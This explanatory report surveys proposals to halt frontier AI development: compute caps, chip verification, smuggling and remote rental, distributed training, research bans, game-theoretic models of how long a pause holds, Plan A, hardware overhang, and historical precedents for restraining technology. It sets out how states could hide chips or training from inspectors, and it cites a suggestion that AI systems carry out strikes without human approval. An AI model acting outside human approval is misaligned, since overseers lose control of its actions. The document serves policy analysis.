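Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, although the vast majority of methods need years of development. Access can make up for missing technology, because inspectors who are allowed to enter a data center and read its code don't need sealed boxes. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the chips switched off. How soon a halt could begin therefore depends mostly on how much access governments would grant their rivals.

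### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on controls built into the chips. Chips could be built to perform only a set number of operations, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or stop working unless a regulator renewed their license. A global register would record who owns the chips, sellers would have to check their customers' identities, and governments would control exports and production. Most of these mechanisms come from Scher and Thiergart's survey, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

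Better methods make any fixed cap obsolete. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into such methods, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the cap whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute. Lowering the cap would interfere less with science than a ban would, but regulators would always be reacting to past progress. Each reduction would also bring more ordinary computer users under the rules.

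### Harms that need few chips

Controls on large computing clusters don't prevent harms that need only a small one. Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, estimated in *Small models, big threats* how much computing power some of these harms take. He broke real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images into the texts, pictures and recordings an attacker would have to generate. He measured the work on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, using models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and varied assumptions such as image size and message length.

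Ten V100s would be enough for every campaign, even at the high end of the estimates. They cost a few thousand dollars second-hand and together have little more computing speed than a single H100. Attackers could run many of the campaigns on one V100 or a powerful Apple desktop computer. The draft agreement would not regulate any of this equipment.

Lowering the limits far enough to catch such attackers would first restrict many people doing ordinary work. Puri measured five ordinary tasks, including predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and recognizing objects for self-driving cars, and each took more computing power than any of the attacks. An attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the computing power used for one typical biomedical experiment.

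The study measures how much computing power an attack would need, not whether it would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for all the campaigns. He expects they soon will be, because the model size needed for a given score on a set of standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. He also cites supporting experiments, including one in which a model with only 7 billion weights persuaded people on political questions better than a human comparison group did.

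This is a strong objection to presenting chip controls as a remedy for AI fraud or propaganda. It is a weaker objection to using them to prevent superintelligence, unless a small cluster can eventually train that too. Puri thinks controls on computing power still help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and drone swarms. For other threats, he favors testing what models can do, defensive AI and greater resilience.

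### Chips already sold, smuggled or rented

Millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and nobody had kept a central record of them. Scher and colleagues reject the argument, made by some people, that these chips hardly matter because new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. They say the danger depends on how many chips escape inspection, not on their share of the total. By their figures for chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the 10²⁴ cap in about twelve days. A training run of that size might well be harmless, since dozens of existing models used more computation, but the same chips could keep working for years.

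Governments could find existing chips by requiring owners to report large clusters and comparing the reports with the sales records of chipmakers and dealers. They could also buy chips from owners who did not want to move them, and buy broken ones so that nobody repaired them in secret. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. These methods should work well against companies and private owners, but less well where the government itself is hiding the chips, because it also runs the search.

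Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Even the low figure exceeds Horinger's computing capacity. If the chips are scattered among many small owners, they are less useful for a large training run but also harder to find.

Legal sales may soon add to China's supply of AI chips. Since January 15, 2026, the US government has reviewed exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

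Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) described a possible gap in US enforcement that could have let companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia acquire advanced Nvidia chips without a license. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sales to companies with headquarters in China need a license even when the chips go to other countries, but its guidance did not require legitimate data-center operators to stop using chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

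Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centers instead of buying and importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, explains that the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If so, access to chips still limits even a developer that uses computing power efficiently.

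Controlling who rents chips does not reveal what the renters do with them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that, without checks on customers, the US government cannot know how China is using computing power. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would monitor large clusters in member countries no matter who rented them, so renting would matter less. But that agreement needs China's cooperation, while the export rules aim to keep computing power away from Chinese companies. A government that expects to lose access to foreign chips has good reason to build its own supply chain and less reason to let American inspectors into it.

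### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also split a training run among many small clusters and connect them over long distances. Scher and Thiergart expected this technique to improve and considered it one of the main difficulties for verification. They warned that inspectors might have to monitor data centers with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, because a developer could use several such centers for one training run.

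Suppose a state hid 80 clusters of 16 H100s each, at a cost of about $40 million. If the slow links between the clusters caused no delay, they could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimated total for training GPT-4, in about six months. In practice the links would slow training by an amount that depends on the method. Each cluster would be small enough to avoid the declaration requirement, as long as nobody noticed they were working together.

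The draft agreement tries to close this gap by counting chips as one cluster if they work on a task together or if the links between machines are faster than 25 gigabits a second, well above an ordinary internet connection. This makes the scheme illegal but does not help anyone detect it. Police could still notice someone buying 1,280 chips, and the people who ran the clusters might inform on their employer. The agreement also forbids research into better ways to train AI across scattered sites, but methods that researchers have already published would remain available.

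### Why proponents want to restrict research too

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is unavoidable here because AI improves through both more computing power and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the clusters that inspectors must find will shrink at the same rate. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

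Sudden advances worry them more than this steady decline because inspectors would have little warning. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach might need far fewer chips, and inspections would then fail to detect it. The ban on designing more efficient chips has a similar purpose, since a data center that uses less power is easier to hide.

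The proposal would be easier to enforce if few people could do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps several hundred are critical to frontier models. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with a group of that size. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

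Checking research is harder than checking chips because a new method may exist only in someone's notes. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a large secret project, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach without being noticed. They rely partly on the law itself, since most researchers want to obey it and keep their jobs. A group that continued in secret would have to work without most of its former colleagues, open funding, or the published research the field has relied on.

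## How long would a halt hold?

If researchers keep finding better methods despite a ban, a chip limit that is strict enough in the first year will be too loose by the third, even if every government complies.

### The shrinking threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the limit that Scher and colleagues set for undeclared clusters would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. By then, inspectors would have to monitor anyone who owned a single H100. The cap on training runs would also have to fall, from 10²⁴ operations to about 10²³ after two years.

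A research ban that worked only partly would still make a halt last longer. If required compute falls by a factor of *r* each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to one after ln 16 / ln *r* years. That is two and a half years when *r* is 3, almost seven when it is 1.5, and about fifteen when it is 1.2. But a single advance as large as the transformer would take the limit from 16 chips to about two at once. In such an emergency, the draft agreement lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China must both agree to keep the lower limits.

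Scher and colleagues set the starting limits low, reasoning that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limits probably include some safety margin. But that margin shrinks as fast as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Even if the first dangerous model needed a thousand times more compute than the rules allow, a threefold yearly fall would use up the margin in a little over six years.

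### A leader and a follower

New chips also weaken a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how quickly, using an economic model of two countries, a leader and a follower. The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering work in AI research, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would go from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

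The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower's progress slows as it catches up. A follower that is six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan's example uses 12 months, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Given that assumption, the model implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but nobody has measured this share directly.

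A leader that halts alone can stay ahead for only a year. If both countries halt, the gap between them stays the same, but factories keep delivering chips, and Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. A follower that breaks the agreement in month 24 has the same capability as on the first day but 16 times as much compute, so it catches up with the halted leader in 5.7 months instead of 12. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its program, so it shrinks as the halt continues, even while both countries comply.

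### What the monitoring has to achieve

Gan values a pause that both countries keep at 2.5 for each, an open race at 1.0 for each, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer at 3.2 for the country that makes it. Cheating on the pause therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes unanswered. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheating country loses 1.5 because it ends up in a race. Cheating no longer has an expected gain once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

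The less time inspectors have to find a secret program, the more intensive monitoring they need to reach the same 32%. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough monitoring only while the response window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below this in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but monitoring would cost the two governments more than the pause was worth to them.

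Gan repeats the calculation under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's compute and relies only on its own research | Never |
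| The countries are equal, and a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |

Shared safety research makes the pause less risky, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds until month 31.8, when a country that cheats no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

### How much the date depends on assumptions

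The response window shrinks in every variation Gan tries, as long as there is a window to begin with. The dates are much less certain because they depend on the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, which Gan chose for illustration, without evidence. The cost covers only resources, but inspections may also expose military secrets, which would make governments less willing to accept monitoring. On the other hand, Gan leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which might make cooperation easier.

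The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, which it might not be. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's. Cheating then helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before the leader passes it again.

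Whether a pause holds also depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be. In this model, they must fear a race but still be willing to join one. The main example assumes they see a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. If they believed the 80% that Gan's own simulation gives, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had reduced the danger, and the pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If they put the risk at 28%, they would have so little to gain from pausing that cooperation would fail almost immediately.

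The 32% standard will not satisfy people who think a single secret project could kill everyone. It makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time. By Gan's formula, limiting its chance of success to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even on the first day.

### Does Plan A pass the test?

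Gan presents the model as a test for one proposal, Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The plan's premise, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

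The two governments reach an agreement in 2029 and move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI improve up to a ceiling that they raise together. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, vast numbers of these AIs work inside guarded data centers on how to build superintelligence safely.

The plan deliberately avoids a much longer halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains that governments might abandon the deal, as they have abandoned arms control treaties. A country might also have hidden some of its chips. The Project expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Dangerous training would also eventually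 need only as much hardware as a university laboratory has, which is too little for inspectors to find.

A five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but the comparison is not quite fair because chip stocks would grow more slowly under Plan A. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organization Forethought, cites the Project's figures for the years after 2033, which imply that stocks double about every 18 months. Slower growth gives the pause more time. But the plan also makes the two countries more alike, because they share a ceiling and publish their algorithms, and the American advantage in compute falls from ten to one to less than two to one.

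Gan's formula for equal countries therefore fits Plan A better than the main example does. If compute doubles every 18 months, and again assuming that a lead worth 12 months of progress is decisive, cooperation lasts about 31 months, roughly half the planned pause. If monitoring cost 40% less than Gan assumes, cooperation would last until too little of the pause remained to make cheating worthwhile. Whether Plan A would hold therefore depends on the cost of monitoring, which nobody knows.

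Even a pass would offer limited reassurance, because Gan's equal countries pause when AI can automate engineering, while Plan A pauses when AI reaches the level of top experts. A country that cheated at that point could put millions of expert AI researchers to work at once, and might need days instead of months.

### The chips that pile up

Critics of a pause call this stock of unused potential a hardware overhang. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes Nora Belrose's version of the objection. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, AI systems will run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use all of this improvement as soon as the pause ended. AI would advance in a jump instead of in steps, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems.

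PauseAI calls this a serious concern and would pause progress in hardware too. It opposes restarting on a fixed date and wants development to resume only when people know how to build safe AI. That answers the objection if the pause ends as planned, but it helps less if the agreement collapses, because no one could then decide how quickly developers could use the stored chips.

Forethought worries about this kind of collapse. By its reading of the Project's figures, Plan A multiplies the world's compute by about 100 between 2030 and 2033, and by another 100 by 2040. The Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, becomes about five times faster with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down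 in 2040.

The Project proposes that the United States and China hold each other's compute hostage. American data centers would stand in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would work only while China kept sending encrypted permission. Chinese data centers would stand in Canada under the same arrangement. If one country cheated, the other would disable its chips and destroy its data centers.

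Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. A country that retaliated against a cheater would lose its own data centers in return. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then could make up most of the economy. China would even end up relatively weaker, because the chips that survived in storage would be split about ten to one in America's favor. A delay of a few days could be fatal, so Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the strikes without human approval, though many people would find that as alarming as the problem it is meant to solve.

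How much the overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. As Forethought points out, someone who expects a 99% chance of extinction loses little if a failed pause makes the explosion faster. But for someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the pause itself could create the danger.

Gan's model gives some support to the case for a pause. A two-year mutual pause cuts the simulated chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% because safety research continues, even though compute keeps growing. This result assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is 79%, compared with 99% in a race.

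The main alternative is to stop making AI chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. That would leave far less of an overhang, and Gan's response window, which shrinks only because compute grows, would stop shrinking. Forethought leans toward starting this way, partly because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centers and factories they had already built. It acknowledges that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow.

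Continued software progress would also make the threshold shrink again. In the discussion below the Project's announcement, one critic expects researchers to discover an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would forbid them to share such work. A member of the Project replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* wrote that sudden improvements that work with little compute have been rare. If that continues, tight limits on chips could hold for a long time even without a research ban. A participant in the first discussion guessed 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but gave no supporting calculation.

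### How much time waiting periods would buy

Plan A may start too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In the Project's own scenario, the agreement comes two years after that. They moved their forecasts earlier after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

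Companies and governments could adopt milder measures sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has promised to try waiting 14 days. Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such waits would gain in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

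The longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

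Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would achieve even less. The model predicts that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets companies practice.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They based their estimates on the same model as Lifland, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will provide.

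A country that adopts waiting periods alone may also lose some of their benefit if a rival keeps racing. Gan simulates a rule that makes the leader's researchers use an older model. The rule reduces the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but when the follower keeps racing, the combined risk from both countries rises from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up.

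The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about the US slowing down alone. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Gan's model already includes part of this effect, since less knowledge diffuses from a slower leader, but the combined risk in the model still rises.

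## Has a dangerous technology ever been stopped after it had spread?

Governments and scientists have tried to stop many technologies, including some that were already in use around the world. Their attempts are a way to test the belief that nobody can stop a useful technology, which makes any effort to slow AI look futile to people who hold it.

### Lists of restrained technologies

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Small obstacles can also delay a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in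 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, summarizes three case studies in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Drug companies could have tested covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

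*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more ordinary examples: private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, and every US state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. Yudkowsky and Soares think many such rules do more harm than good. They argue that it would be absurd to hold back medicine and housing but not a technology that would kill everyone. However, a licensing exam doesn't stop people from cutting hair, and it works whether or not other countries have one. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop the activity completely and everywhere, and only the uranium example comes close to that.

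Longer lists exist, but most of their cases need more study. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts names chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a plausible case it has not investigated. The researcher Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis. A list of successes also can't show how often restraint fails, so it helps to compare a few cases in detail, including a clear failure.

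### Nuclear weapons

The Baruch Plan of 1946, the first plan to control the atomic bomb, was proposed when only the United States had one. It would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

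By 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The treaty let the five keep their weapons and required all other members not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance mainly by accounting for uranium and plutonium. Producing either in a form suitable for bombs takes large, expensive plants.

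Several countries cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq hid a weapons program that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But South Africa dismantled its six bombs and then let inspectors check its uranium. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts nine nuclear-armed states, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

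Governments have also used force to uphold these limits. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. The dispute with Iran continued after the strike. A year later the IAEA was still demanding information about Iran's stockpile, according to Euronews' *UN nuclear watchdog demands stockpile 'information' from Iran* (2026), and it has since reported Iran to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Disagreement over Iran also deadlocked the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026).

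Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. But people who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone would consider the same result for AI a complete failure.

### Biological weapons

Several countries had developed biological weapons by 1972, when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

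The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got their first detailed account of the program from a senior scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992.

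The program was easy to hide because a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. No country openly has biological weapons today, so the convention has probably helped make them unacceptable. But for almost two decades it mainly restrained the countries that wanted to comply.

### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in spray cans and refrigerators all over the world in 1974, when chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. They later tightened it into a phase-out, with deadlines of 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones.

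Members of the Montreal Protocol report how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals they produce and trade, restrict trade with nonmembers, and pay into a fund that helps poorer countries switch to substitutes. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in the 2010s factories in eastern China secretly used one of the banned gases to make foam. Monitoring stations detected the emissions, which fell again after researchers published the findings and China cracked down.

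The best example of people stopping a dangerous technology after it had spread is the Montreal Protocol. Every country has joined it, and the ozone layer is recovering. The protocol ended production of CFCs but did not recall the refrigerators already in use. It could leave them because refrigerators wear out, unlike copies of an AI model.

### Edited babies

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries soon banned human cloning. Gene editing spread further before limits took effect. Thousands of laboratories use CRISPR, a cheap tool developed in 2012, and many could try it on human embryos. Dozens of countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but no worldwide treaty does, and no international inspectors visit clinics. Enforcement depends on national law, ethics boards, and what other scientists will tolerate.

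The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the rule. In November 2018 he announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The authorities had not stopped him beforehand, and the public learned of the births only because of press reports and his announcement.

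Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. But any advantage would take a generation to appear, and parents who want to avoid passing on an inherited disease can usually have embryos screened instead.

### Encryption

Until the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a weapon and required a license to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case without charges. Meanwhile his supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people in other countries scanned it back into computers.

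The government could not see who copied the program or take the copies back. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption once made for export under those controls, which let attackers read supposedly secure connections.

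### Why some limits worked

Five features help explain these results. The entries below are rough judgments.

| | Scarce physical input | Visible violations | Good substitutes | Little to gain by cheating | Harm already shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| CFCs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
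| Heritable gene editing | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Frontier training** | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| **Copied weights** | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

The limits on CFCs worked best, under almost entirely favorable conditions. Gene editing shows that a restriction can hold even when no necessary input is scarce, if few people badly want the product. Scarce material mattered more for nuclear weapons because many governments wanted the bomb. Some of those governments could also rely partly on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead.

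Scher and colleagues cite another precedent for their draft agreement, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. Countries adopted it in 1995, before armies relied on these weapons. The protocol has no inspectors, but countries gave up little by signing because their armies had many other ways to disable an enemy. It shows that governments will sometimes ban a weapon before it has done much harm, though superintelligence would be far harder to give up.

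Training frontier AI most resembles making nuclear weapons. An article in the magazine Persuasion argues that both depend on a large industrial process that inspectors could trace. If frontier training stopped, existing models and specialized medical AI could replace some of what people would lose.

Nuclear weapons differ from AI most in the harm they had already done. Everyone who negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Hatz's review also includes the argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. The United States and China do not yet see AI this way.

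Copied weights are more like encryption software such as PGP, because nobody can take the copies back. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Even if a developer never releases a model, it is hard to prove that the model has been deleted. Developers make many copies of the weights during training, and Barnett calls proving their deletion an unsolved problem. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its bombs, but a developer that had deleted every copy of its model would have nothing comparable to show a rival government. A halt that begins before anyone trains a dangerous model is therefore much easier to verify than one that begins afterward.

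### When cheating pays

Governments want powerful AI partly because they fear a rival will get it first. Grace uses simple games to show that this fear does not always make racing the best choice. In an ordinary arms race, a country loses one unit by building a weapon, and a country that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, but both are worse off than if neither had built.

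Grace then adds a 50% chance that building AI destroys everything, in which case each country loses ten units. A country that builds alone now loses one unit on average, but loses nothing if both hold back. If the other country builds, a country loses six units by building too and ten by holding back. Each country therefore does best by copying the other.

The same calculation can be done for any chance of catastrophe *p*. A country that builds alone gets 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint once *p* exceeds 45%. If its rival builds, a country that also builds gets −1 − 10*p*, which is worse than the −10 it gets from holding back once *p* exceeds 90%. Both countries therefore race when *p* is below 45%, and neither does when it is above 90%. In between, each country holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

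Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the games show why Yudkowsky and Soares expect even hostile governments to keep to a ban. They think people who predict cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction, and they concede that some country might accept those odds. But they think leaders who understood that superintelligence meant near-certain death would not want to cheat. Their case therefore depends on persuading leaders that the risk is very high, because leaders who thought it was 20% might find it appalling and still race.

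### The skeptics' reading

AI Impacts has doubts about its own evidence. It often could not tell who would have profited from the forgone technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air, which a power company can't sell. AI developers expect to keep more of the value they create. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a 2023 essay by the AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger, argues that politicians will find it harder to restrict AI than nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and may recover its costs a few years later.

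AI Impacts also notes that the dangers of most technologies grow with the amount people build, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be good enough.

The law paper *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that prohibition alone rarely stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. This description fits the Soviet program and the encryption controls but not CFCs, although smugglers did trade in them.

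The economist Robin Hanson worries instead that resistance works too well. He thinks people who resisted big changes in the past have usually blocked them indefinitely rather than delaying them until they were safe. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that many countries still run dozens of nuclear reactors. Another pointed out that people can see what they lose from a ban only because other regions don't have one. A worldwide pause on AI would leave no region for comparison, so an excessive pause might last a long time before anyone could prove it was a mistake.

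### How much power would a ban give governments?

Some critics accept that governments could stop AI for a long time but fear the kind of government this would require. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that a world government strong enough to enforce a lasting ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

The argument starts from the price of computation, which has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, continued progress in hardware would cancel the increase within seven to ten years. To keep the ban effective, governments would also have to stop hardware progress. Better methods often come from small groups that share ideas, so stopping the development of such methods would mean policing what researchers say to each other.

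Every country would also be tempted to leave the agreement. Most governments would like to get rid of tax havens but have failed to. A country that developed advanced AI alone might gain far more than a tax haven does. Once an ordinary computer could train a dangerous system, officials would have to watch everyone who owned a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described an extreme version, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that software and officials monitor constantly. Habits of surveillance and distrust might continue after the danger had passed.

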